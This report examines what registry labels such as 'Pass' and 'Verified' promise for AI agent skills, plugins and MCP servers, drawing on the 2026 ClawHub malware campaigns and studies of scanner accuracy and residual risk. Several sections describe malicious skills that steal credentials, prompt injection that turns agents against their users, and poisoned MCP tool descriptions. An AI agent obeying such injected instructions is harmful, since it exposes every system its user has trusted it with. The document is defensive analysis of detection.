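# What labels such as "scanned", "certified" and "safe" should promise for AI agent components

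## What is being labelled, and what do the labels now say?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act for its user, such as by reading and writing files, running commands, sending messages and calling online services. People extend their agents with parts that others have written, much as they add extensions to a web browser. These parts, which include skills, plugins and MCP servers, are called agent components. Users usually find components in a registry, which is a public catalogue or marketplace. Many registries show a label beside each component, which is a word, badge or seal such as "Pass", "Verified" or "Safe". The issuer of a label is the body that awards or displays it and is responsible for it. Most labels rely on a scanner, which is software that inspects a component and reports signs of danger.

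### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, gives instructions for a task in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* that an agent loads a skill's whole text into its working context and follows it if the skill's description seems useful for the task at hand. Only about one in ten of the 67,453 skills they collected from one registry on 31 May 2026 included code files, so a scanner mostly has to judge prose.

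A plugin combines several parts in one download. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a plugin for the design program Figma that contains the connection to Figma and skills for turning designs into working pages. Plugins for Claude can also include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. It may run on the user's machine or on someone else's. The server sends the agent a natural-language description of each tool, which the agent may treat as an instruction. Attackers have exploited this by hiding commands in a description or by changing it after users had come to rely on the tool.

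Installing any of these components gives it the agent's permissions, because it has no separate account with narrower rights. When a skill's text tells the agent to run a command, the agent runs it with whatever access the user has given the agent. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, also rates scripts a high concern because they "run with full environment access". In February 2026, The Hacker News quoted the security researcher Ian Ahl, who contrasted skills with browser extensions, which run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited reach. A bad extension compromises one system, whereas a bad skill can reach every system for which the agent holds credentials.

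### The ClawHub incidents of early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills and plugins. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues from the security company Snyk, found that uploads to the skill marketplaces were flat until mid-January 2026, then climbed to hundreds a day by early February. On 1 February, the firm Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub were malicious. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, Koi traced 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. The malicious skills posed as useful tools, then installed password stealers, opened remote access to the machine or copied out credentials.

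Snyk's team examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh, at almost the same time and confirmed that 76 were malicious. That is 2 per cent of the skills it examined, compared with 12 per cent for Koi. Part of the gap is probably because Snyk worked from a scraped copy of ClawHub and counted a skill only after someone had confirmed it by hand, but the difference is still a reason for caution about any single estimate of how common malicious skills are. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91 per cent also used prompt injection, text written to make an agent obey the attacker instead of its user.

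OpenClaw responded on 7 February (OneClickClaw, *Managed AI Hosting Just Got a Security Upgrade*, 2026) by announcing that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. VirusTotal is a Google-owned service that runs files past some seventy antivirus engines. In the same announcement, OpenClaw told users, "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe." Its reason was that antivirus engines look for known malicious files, and a skill that uses plain-English instructions to make an agent do something harmful contains no such file. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and still found five malicious skills that the new checks had not blocked.

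### From upload to label on ClawHub

The pipeline that OpenClaw announced in February had seven steps.

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with fixed compression and timestamps, so that the same files always produce the same archive. It adds a small file naming the publisher and the version history.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the archive, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the archive changes.
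3. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has already analysed that exact archive with its AI tool, the stored verdict comes back at once.
4. If not, ClawHub uploads the whole archive for a fresh scan.
5. VirusTotal's AI tool, Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads the skill from SKILL.md outward. It summarises what the skill would do: whether it downloads and runs outside code, touches sensitive data, uses the network or steers the agent into unsafe behaviour.
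6. A "benign" verdict approves the skill automatically. A "suspicious" verdict adds a warning but leaves the skill available, and a "malicious" verdict blocks the download.
7. ClawHub scans every active skill again each day, in case one has turned malicious.

A skill could therefore be approved without a person reading it. By the middle of the year, OpenClaw had expanded the check and moved it ahead of publication. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an OpenAI Codex agent received the output of three scanners: VirusTotal; OpenClaw's own static analysis, which searches code and text for dangerous patterns; and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that compares a skill's stated purpose with its instructions and the access it requests. OpenClaw's review system, ClawScan, then weighed those findings and the publisher's history and gave a verdict of Clean, Suspicious or Malicious.

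OpenClaw has kept changing its mix of scanners. In June 2026 its *Security Audits* page, which explains the labels to users, listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's own risk analysis. By September OpenClaw had added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and by late November it had removed VirusTotal from the list. Users saw the same label throughout, and in both June and November "Pass" meant "No visible issue above low risk was found". The word "visible" matters because OpenClaw hides findings in which it has low confidence. ClawScan also does not execute the skill, according to an audit page on ClawHub.

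ClawHub shows a risk level of Low, Medium or High next to the status, based on how much power the component would have if it worked as intended. A harmless skill may be labelled "Review" and "Medium" simply because it publishes posts from the user's account. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, when ClawHub blocks a version as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version, and moderators can lift a hold after confirming a false alarm.

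### Labels in use at the end of 2026

Other registries use similar words for different checks. Three outside security firms, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. According to the site's guide *Auditing Skills*, each firm gives its own Pass, Warn or Fail. Gen concentrates on dangerous commands, prompt injection and data theft, Socket on the outside software that a skill pulls in, and Snyk on credentials and third-party content. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says that a skill flagged as malicious is hidden from search and from the leaderboard, but a user who goes straight to its page sees only a warning before installing. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that in November 2026 a fake copy of a popular skill was still on skills.sh after passing all three scans,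 although it installs a Windows password stealer.

NVIDIA labels skills for its own products "verified", by which it means that it has catalogued, scanned, evaluated and signed the skill, and documented it with a skill card, a sheet stating the owner, licence, dependencies and known risks. To evaluate a skill, NVIDIA has agents attempt the same tasks with and without it. NVIDIA's launch announcement left evaluation out of the definition and promised it for later, so skills verified under that first definition met a lower standard.

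NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes a process in which the team behind a skill must fix high-risk findings or record why it accepts them, so a verified skill can have known high-risk findings. The scan also leaves out some folders, while the signature covers every file, so a valid signature can confirm the integrity of files that the scanner never inspected.

The MCP Registry, the official registry for MCP servers, promises far less. It authenticates namespaces, which means a publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain before listing a server under the matching name. It leaves scanning server code to others. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but the registry's *Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

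In November 2026, Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* reported that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only when a company pays for the Enterprise plan. Anthropic's own documentation partly supports this. According to *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Anthropic scans skills and plugins that members upload only on Enterprise plans, where scanning has been on by default since 2 October for organisations that had not chosen a setting. Organisations on the smaller Team plans normally start with a setting that publishes members' skills to the shared library without review.

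In the public directory, by contrast, Anthropic runs a security scan on each version of a submitted plugin before that version can go live, and by default one of its reviewers publishes the versions that pass. The documentation does not distinguish between customers on different plans. Novaknown's claim is therefore true of files that a small company gets from outside the directory, but not of plugins it gets from the directory.

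Even on Enterprise plans, the scan skips MCP servers, skills the organisation had before scanning began, and organisations with certain data-protection settings. A pass produces no message, so a skill without a warning banner may have passed, may never have been scanned, or may have failed before an administrator chose "Allow anyway", which removes the banner for everyone.

| Issuer and place | Word shown | Check behind it | Who runs the check | Who or what is covered |
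|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, on ClawHub | Pass, Review, Warn, Malicious, Pending or Error, with a risk level | SkillSpector, A.I.G (skills only) and ClawScan's risk analysis | OpenClaw, with tools from NVIDIA and Tencent | Submitted releases of skills and plugins |
| Vercel, on skills.sh | Pass, Warn or Fail from each auditor; Gen adds a risk level such as "SAFE" | Three automated audits | Gen, Socket and Snyk | Skills published on the site |
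| NVIDIA, in its own catalogue | Verified | Cataloguing, scan, evaluation, signature and skill card | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's own skills |
| Anthropic, in its public directory | The listing itself; "Anthropic Verified" on some plugins | Rule checks and a security scan of each version; further quality and safety review for the badge | Anthropic | Everyone who installs from the directory |
| Anthropic, for uploads inside an organisation | Nothing for a pass; a caution banner for a warning; a block for a fail | Claude reads the files for signs of malicious behaviour | Anthropic | Enterprise plans, with exceptions |
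| MCP Registry | The publisher's authenticated name; no security word | Proof of control over an account or domain | The registry | Publishers of MCP servers, not their code |

### Five things an issuer can assert

With any of these labels an issuer may be asserting one or more of five things, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. A particular publisher released the component. The MCP Registry asserts this and little else. A known publisher is no proof of harmless behaviour: ClawScan rated one skill for controlling Roku televisions suspicious although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it included poorly disclosed channels through which commands could arrive without clear access control.
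2. Someone ran a check. "Scanned" asserts only this, and it means little until the issuer adds which check, on which files and when.
3. The check gave a certain result. "Pass" and "benign" belong here, as does the sentence "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean", which ClawHub used as its model wording for VirusTotal results in June.
4. The component meets a named standard. NVIDIA's "verified" is an assertion of this sort, since the company publishes its requirements and an outsider can hold a skill against them. "Certified" ought to be one too, but without a published standard nobody can test the claim.
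5. Using the component is safe. Gen prints "SAFE" as a risk level, and the ClawHub audit page that disclaims any execution of the skill also concludes that the skill "appears safe for searching registry data".

An issuer can support the first four from its own records, because they concern a past event or a fixed set of files. Safety in use depends on what happens later, on a machine the issuer has never seen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that downloads its instructions from a remote server on every run. Even if the publisher were genuine and the scan accurate, the server's operator could change what every user's agent does without touching the published files.

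A label can promise more than the analysis published with it supports. On 9 October 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) gave "Pass" and "Risk Level: SAFE" to a skill that updates the outside packages in a software project. In the analysis below those ratings, Gen notes that the skill feeds untrusted text to the agent without marking it as separate or cleaning it before it enters commands, so malicious data could influence the agent. Gen may well be right that the skill's files contain no attack, but "SAFE" reads as a promise about what happens when the skill is used.

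### The vocabulary of accuracy

The value of a result such as "Pass" depends on how often the check misses harmful components and how often it flags harmless ones. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal's flags with ClawScan's final verdicts for the same 67,453 skills, and their published counts illustrate the arithmetic.

| | ClawScan: malicious | ClawScan: clean or suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
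| VirusTotal flagged it | 150 | 5,075 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal did not flag it | 56 | 62,172 | 62,228 |
| Total | 206 | 67,247 | 67,453 |

Suppose for now that the skills ClawScan labels "malicious" are exactly the harmful ones. The base rate is the share of all components that are harmful before any check, here 206 of 67,453, or 0.3 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of harmful components that the check flags, here 150 of 206, or 73 per cent; the other 27 per cent is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of harmless components that the check does not flag, here 62,172 of 67,247, or 92 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged components that are harmful, here 150 of 5,225, or 3 per cent. A check can therefore leave nine in ten harmless skills unflagged and still be wrong about almost all the skills it flags, because harmless skills outnumber harmful ones by more than three hundred to one.

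All of these figures assume that the reference standard, the judgment an evaluator treats as correct when measuring a scanner, is right. Here that standard is an automated verdict, which an OpenAI model produced for nearly every skill. ClawScan also received VirusTotal's findings as input, so the two will agree more often than independent scanners would. Koc and colleagues state that they measured agreement among detectors, not correctness.

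Moving the line between harmful and harmless changes the figures just as much. If ClawScan's 25,504 "suspicious" skills count as harmful along with the 206 "malicious" ones, the base rate rises to 38 per cent, VirusTotal's sensitivity falls from 73 per cent to 13, and its precision rises from 3 per cent to 65, even though the scan results are the same. Even "malicious" is broader than it sounds. One skill was given that label for openly helping agents get past the tests that websites use to keep bots out, which may do no harm to the person who installs it.

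## How accurate are the scanners behind the labels?

The scanners' measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people judged a set of ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best of three scanners had flagged 61 per cent of the skills that these reviewers thought needed attention, and the other two had flagged 25 and 22 per cent. The top score on Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* works out at 389 skills caught out of 390. The gap comes mainly from which skills the evaluators chose and whose judgment they treated as correct.

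### What each kind of scanner inspects

Koc and colleagues describe three families of scanner on ClawHub, each with its own blind spot.

- Malware reputation. Besides looking for known malware, VirusTotal checks the reputation of web addresses. It cannot judge harmful instructions, or whether a skill asks for more access than its task needs.
- Code patterns. Static analysis looks for signs such as exposed passwords, dangerous commands and downloads from untrusted places. Its rules take no account of purpose, although a command that deletes files is alarming in a weather tool and normal in a disk cleaner.
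- AI reading of instructions. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model that checks a skill's instructions against its stated purpose. It lacks VirusTotal's records of known malware and may not see all the code in the folder.

Many products mix these methods. Cisco's scanner applies fixed rules and can also use a language model. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub lists as A.I.G, uses an AI agent that explores the folder, compares the code with its stated purpose and then reviews its own findings.

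None of these scanners fully observes what happens when an agent uses a skill. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Tencent's technical report on AI-Infra-Guard, states that the scanner never executes the skill. Koc and colleagues write that none of the three scanners they studied fully observes behaviour at run time. The same instructions can have different effects depending on the user's task, the agent's permissions and whatever else the agent reads. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which presents a set of 263 risky skills from public marketplaces, warns that seemingly harmless skills can contain risks that emerge only during execution. Koc and colleagues think that running a skill in a sandbox and recording its actions would give the most accurate evidence, but that doing this for a whole registry would be expensive.

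### How often scanners agree

The three scanners on ClawHub rarely flag the same skills. Of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues collected, at least one scanner flagged 35,600 as "suspicious" or "malicious". Of those flagged skills, 81.9 per cent had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69 per cent of the collection.

The scanners' different flagging rates partly explain why they agreed so rarely. SkillSpector flagged 49 per cent of all skills, VirusTotal 8 per cent and static analysis 7 per cent, so all three could have flagged at most 4,434 of the same skills. If they had flagged skills independently, all three would have flagged about 170 of the same ones. The actual number is above chance, but far below what three tests for the same property should produce.

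Koc and colleagues also compared the flags with ClawScan's final verdict.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the "suspicious" skills but only 14 of the 206 "malicious" ones, while VirusTotal did the reverse. According to Koc and colleagues, this is because antivirus engines recognise harmful code, whereas broad permissions and poor disclosure can be found only by reading the instructions. SkillSpector often flags a skill for how much it can do rather than for any wrongdoing. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received a SkillSpector risk score of 100 and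 a clean verdict from ClawScan. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct because the skill is open about what it does.

ClawScan's verdicts are automated and draw on the scanners' findings, so the table shows which verdicts accompany each scanner's flags, but not which scanner was right.

Scanners on other registries disagree too. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh: the site's three auditors, Cisco's scanner and their own analyser, which used GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

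### What two reviewers found on ClawHub

To find out which scanner is right, someone has to judge the skills independently. Xiong and Zhang started with 61,990 ClawHub skills that had usable results from VirusTotal, static analysis and an AI-based scanner in June 2026. The three disagreed on 23,702 of them. The researchers then kept only the skills whose latest version matched, file by file, a copy archived in March, which left 276. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154.

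From this pool they drew 180 skills, 80 with a flag and 100 without, with every combination of flags represented. Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, judged all 180 separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed to flag 69 skills and leave 111 unflagged.

In this study, "flag" means that a skill raises a definite concern about privacy, money or data integrity that a person should review, not that the skill is malicious. Access to something sensitive was not enough by itself. A scanner with a sensitivity of 61 per cent on this test has not necessarily missed 39 per cent of malware, because the worst problem in some of the skills it missed may have been a poorly explained payment feature.

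Xiong and Zhang weighted each judgment by the number of skills it stood for, so their results describe the pool of 276 rather than ClawHub as a whole. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals, which indicate how far the figures might shift with a different sample.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 61% (53–70) | 81% (76–87) | 67% (56–78) |
| Static analysis | 22% (17–27) | 95% (92–99) | 75% (57–92) |
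| VirusTotal | 25% (19–31) | 85% (81–88) | 51% (39–63) |

The reviewers thought that about 37 of the 154 skills cleared by all three scanners (24 per cent) still deserved a flag.

Combining the three scanners would have helped little. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. A user who heeded a warning from any of the scanners would have caught about 65 per cent of these, compared with 61 per cent from the AI-based scanner alone, but specificity would have fallen from 81 per cent to about 69 per cent. A label that lists several scanners may therefore look much stronger than a label that lists one, even if the extra scanners detect little more.

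This is the most direct evidence on ClawHub's scanners, because reviewers judged the skills without knowing the scan results. But it is narrow, since it excludes skills that appeared or changed after the March archive, and other reviewers might set a different threshold for "needs review".

### False alarms

Scanners flag far more skills than anyone has shown to be malicious. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected marketplace results in early 2026, scanners had flagged 46.8 per cent of the skills on ClawHub, 23 per cent on skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory. They suspected that many flags were false alarms, because the scanners examined each skill without the software project around it. Running system commands, for example, is less surprising in a skill that belongs to a project for managing servers.

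To test this, the researchers took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser had rated as high-risk, and that came with a repository, the online folder holding a project's code and documentation. They sampled 3,000 pairs of skill and repository and downloaded 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with its project, and only 15 pairs, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious.

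The 46.8 per cent and 0.52 per cent figures cover different sets of skills, so they do not show that the share of suspicious skills on ClawHub fell. The first is a share of all ClawHub skills, while the second is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged. The second figure excludes ClawHub because skills there have no GitHub repository to examine. It also counts cases in which the repository looked suspicious, whether or not the skill itself was harmful.

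The check on the language model was also small. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign, but that result is still consistent with up to about 15 per cent of flagged repositories being harmful. The study gives good reason to think that context explains many flags, but it does not establish how many malicious skills remain.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners and classified 2,790 findings from harmless skills that the scanners had wrongly blocked. The largest group, 36 per cent, concerned skills accessing credentials or local files, usually for ordinary reasons. One phone-call skill triggered a block by sending its access key to the service that had issued it. Scanners also mistook insecure code, missing documentation and single words such as "system" for signs of an attack.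 Under SkillSpector's own scoring, 45.8 per cent of the skills it had audited on ClawHub received a recommendation against installation.

Scanners correctly flag some faults that aren't malicious. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* compared what 49,943 skills on OpenClaw's registry declared with what their code and instructions did, and found a mismatch in 80 per cent. An automated classifier attributed 81 per cent of the mismatches it examined to oversights by developers, mainly documentation errors, and 19 per cent to hostile intent. A registry that treated every mismatch as dangerous would warn users about most of its skills.

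Observing skills as they run, known as dynamic analysis, may reduce false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compared Cisco's scanner, with its language model switched on, to the paper's own system, which adds dynamic analysis. Each caught 68 of 80 malicious skills, but Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills, while the paper's system flagged five. The two differed in several ways, so the paper does not credit the improvement to its system's design alone.

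### Why benchmark scores are higher

Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) and a research group in Shenzhen built SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of 5,520 cases drawn from a collection of 62,652 marketplace skills. Its public leaderboard uses 556 of the cases: 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. Yang, Zheng and colleagues report results for the scanner AI-Infra-Guard with nine language models. Depending on the model, it caught 95 to 99.7 per cent of the malicious or suspicious skills and wrongly flagged 1 to 19 per cent of the normal ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, it missed one of the 390 malicious or suspicious skills and wrongly flagged 11 of the 166 normal ones.

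Yang, Ying and colleagues ran the same scanner on a sample from SkillTrustBench and on two collections of malicious skills that researchers had found in public registries. The table shows the share of malicious skills the scanner blocked.

| Language model | SkillTrustBench sample (150 skills) | MalSkillBench, registry skills (148) | MalWild, registry skills (95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 91% | 84% | 73% |
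| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 79% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 93% | 47% |

A high benchmark score does not guarantee a similar result elsewhere. With DeepSeek-V4, the scanner blocked 93 per cent of the malicious skills from the benchmark but only nine of the 95 in MalWild. But skills from real registries are not always harder to catch, since GPT-5.4 did almost as well on one registry collection as on the benchmark.

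Many of the malicious cases in scanner benchmarks were constructed for testing rather than found in the wild. They follow a limited set of patterns and are easier to tell from harmless skills than real attacks are. SkillTrustBench draws on real marketplaces, yet Yang, Ying and colleagues counted only 37 malicious skills from the wild in it, compared with 2,783 constructed ones. After they removed duplicates within the benchmark and across other test sets, two of the 37 remained. The static scanner in *SkillAudit* (2026) found 90.9 per cent of 186 problems, but experts had planted those problems in just 29 skills.

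A scanner's measured accuracy depends as much on the labels it is scored against as on the choice of cases. The original researchers had labelled all 157 skills in MalWild as malicious. When Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed them, they confirmed 95, reclassified 34 as benign and set aside the other 28 as risky or unclear. Expert labels can therefore be wrong often enough to change a scanner's score substantially.

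Leaving out unclear cases also makes a test easier. A registry can't leave them out, and ClawScan rated 38 per cent of ClawHub's skills "suspicious". Xiong and Zhang kept borderline skills in their sample and asked whether each needed review, which probably explains part of their much lower figures.

Evaluators must also decide which results count as a flag. Yang, Ying and colleagues counted only "malicious" ratings from ClawHub's own rule-based engine. By that standard, the engine caught 7.4 per cent of 886 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 591 harmless ones. Xiong and Zhang also counted "suspicious" results, and measured a sensitivity of 22 per cent for static analysis, with false alarms on about 5 per cent of the skills that needed no review.

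Detectors that learn from examples also score better when the test resembles their training material. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined skills from 13 public sources and trained a simple detector on the words they contained. When the test skills were drawn at random from the same pool, the detector wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the harmless ones. When they came from sources it had never seen, it still caught 96 per cent of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62 per cent of the harmless ones. It had learned to treat unfamiliar but harmless writing styles as signs of danger.

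Wang and colleagues also tested existing scanners on those unseen sources. With its language model switched off, SkillSpector caught none of the 839 malicious skills. Yang, Ying and colleagues had found that it caught 52 per cent of the malicious skills in their own test in the same mode. The two teams tested different skills, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, while the other team supplied whole folders. An accuracy figure for a scanner therefore means little without the scanner's version, its settings and the files it examined.

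Benchmarks also contain far more malicious skills than registries do. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports an average precision of 0.998 out of 1, but 77 per cent of its test skills were malicious, so ranking them at random would have scored about 0.77. In *SkillGate* (2026), where 9.1 per cent of the test skills were malicious, the ClawVet scanner flagged 756 of 1,500 harmless skills. Even if it had caught all 150 malicious ones, five in six of its flags would have been wrong. That share would be higher if only 2 per cent of skills were malicious, the rate that Snyk's team confirmed by hand in early 2026.

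Some scanners perform well across varied material. Skill-vetter, a set of instructions that makes a coding agent review skills, had the best overall result in the tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues. With the language model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. None of the registries in the study uses it. Cisco's scanner, which the registry skillmd.com uses, caught 95.1 per cent with the same model but flagged 17.8 per cent of harmless skills.

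When AI-based scanners let a malicious skill through, they had usually identified the harmful content but rated it too low or dismissed it. Yang, Ying and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address such errors. On a benchmark they had not used to design the changes, average misses with GPT-5.4 fell from 52 to 32 out of 154, and false alarms also fell. With Qwen3.6, however, misses rose slightly, from 109 to 114.

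AI-based scanners can also give different answers about the same files. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran each one three times with Qwen3.6 and unchanged settings. AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed at least once for 64 per cent of the MalWild skills and 22 per cent of those from SkillTrustBench. Its average score on SkillTrustBench hardly changed, because errors in one run offset errors in another. But a user who sees a "Pass" for a particular skill might have seen a warning if the scanner had been run again.

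Developers can defeat current scanners by designing a component to pass them. Unit 42 acknowledges that its method is not robust against an adversary who has studied it. Cisco states in the documentation for its *Skill Scanner* that the tool "does not certify security" and that a scan with no findings does not guarantee that a skill is harmless.

### MCP servers

There is less evidence on scanners for MCP servers, but it shows similar problems. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, checked a sample of its scanner's findings by hand. Precision was 56 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 62. It was 79 to 93 per cent for problems visible in a short piece of code, such as not specifying which version of an outside package to use, but only 17 to 24 per cent when the answer depended on what the program later did with a value. The study counted undecidable findings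 as false alarms, so these figures are conservative. It could not estimate how many problems the scanner missed across all servers, because nobody knows how many exist.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports another test, of Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 sessions in which an agent had access to MCP servers. The scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of the sessions in which someone had tampered with a server and 16.3 per cent of the others, so its flags did not help to identify the sessions with tampering. The test used only the scanner's pattern rules, without its AI analysis, so the result does not apply to the full product.

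The same researchers tried a tool that monitors system activity while the agent runs. It flagged every session, harmful or not, because its default rules were meant for ordinary servers and the agent's normal behaviour triggered them. Run-time monitoring therefore needs rules suited to agents before its results can improve a label.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that Cisco's AI-based check of MCP servers wrongly rated some powerful but legitimate tools unsafe because it judged them by their descriptions and not by their code. The paper's own system traces how data moves through the code, then tries to confirm each problem by running the server. It raised no false alarms on the paper's set of harmless servers, but it looks for only one class of flaw, in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation.

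## How much does a clean result tell a user?

A user who sees "Pass" beside a component wants to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the component is harmful even though the scanner flagged nothing. That risk depends on the scanner's sensitivity, its specificity, and what share of components were harmful before scanning.

### Bayes' rule for a clean result

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is simplest here in terms of odds, the number of harmful components for each harmless one. If 20 of 100 components are harmful, the odds of harm are 20 to 80, or 0.25.

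Suppose a registry holds H harmful components and G harmless ones, so the odds of harm before any scan are H ÷ G. The scanner gives a clean result to the harmful components it misses, which number H × (1 − sensitivity). It also gives one to the harmless components it leaves unflagged, which number G × specificity. Dividing one by the other gives the odds among components with a clean result:

**odds of harm after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity**

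A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. With a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, the multiplier is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22. Odds of 0.25 then fall to 0.056, and the chance of harm falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

A clean result is reassuring only if this multiplier is below one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the same condition for website seals, which should raise a rational user's trust only if trustworthy sites receive them more often than untrustworthy ones. For a scanner, this means that sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 100 per cent, the total for a scanner that flags components at random, whatever share it flags.

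Edelman also proved that the condition holds exactly when labelled sites are trustworthy more often than unlabelled ones. An outsider can therefore test a label by comparing the share of trustworthy components in a sample with the label and a sample without it.

Two scanners can catch the same number of harmful components, yet a clean result from one can tell a user more than a clean result from the other. In the tests for *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's scanner without its language model and YARA, a tool that matches files against patterns, each caught 73 of 80 malicious skills. Cisco's scanner cleared 27 of the 60 harmless skills, while YARA cleared only 11. Each missed seven malicious skills, so 7 of the 34 clean results from Cisco's scanner were wrong, compared with 7 of 18 from YARA. A third tool, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, caught 26 of the malicious skills and cleared 43 of the harmless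 ones. A clean result from it multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by 0.94, which barely changes them.

### A worked example from ClawHub

Xiong and Zhang compared three ClawHub scanners with human reviewers. About 107 of the 276 skills in their pool, or 39 per cent, deserved a flag, so the odds that a skill deserved one were about 0.63 before any scan.

| Clean result from | Odds multiplier | Share that still deserved a flag |
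|---|---|---|
| No scan | 1 | 39% |
| AI-based scanner | 0.48 | 23% |
| Static analysis | 0.82 | 34% |
| VirusTotal | 0.89 | 36% |

The AI-based scanner cleared about 42 of the 107 skills that deserved a flag and about 137 of the 169 that did not. About 23 per cent of its 179 clean results were wrong. A clean result from VirusTotal hardly changed the likelihood that a skill deserved a flag.

The pool is small, so these figures are rough. The AI-based scanner's residual share is 18 per cent if sensitivity and specificity are both at the favourable ends of their published intervals, and 28 per cent if both are at the unfavourable ends. For VirusTotal the range is 33 to 39 per cent, and at 39 per cent a clean result carries no information.

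The 23 per cent covers anything the reviewers flagged as needing review, so it is also not the chance of installing malware. Bayes' rule requires the base rate and the scanner's accuracy to use the same definition of harm. Combining a 2 per cent malware rate with a sensitivity measured on "needs review" would give a meaningless number.

### Residual risk when harm means malware

Yang, Ying and colleagues tested scanners only on whether a skill was malicious, so their accuracy figures are suitable for working out what a clean result means for malware. ClawHub's own rule engine caught 7.4 per cent of the malicious skills with no false alarms, so a clean result multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by 0.93. Skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 caught 93.0 per cent and cleared 93.7 per cent of the harmless skills, so its clean result multiplies those odds by 0.075.

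The base rate is much less certain. It was about 2 per cent by Snyk's count and about 12 per cent by Koi's, both from early 2026, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16 per cent. Koi's figure fell to about 8 per cent within weeks as ClawHub grew to more than 10,700 skills, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). The next table applies both multipliers to all three rates, using Koi's first count.

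| Source of the base rate | Malicious per 10,000 skills, before any scan | After a clean result from ClawHub's rule engine | After a clean result from skill-vetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Snyk | 191 | 177 | 15 |
| Koi | 1,194 | 1,115 | 100 |

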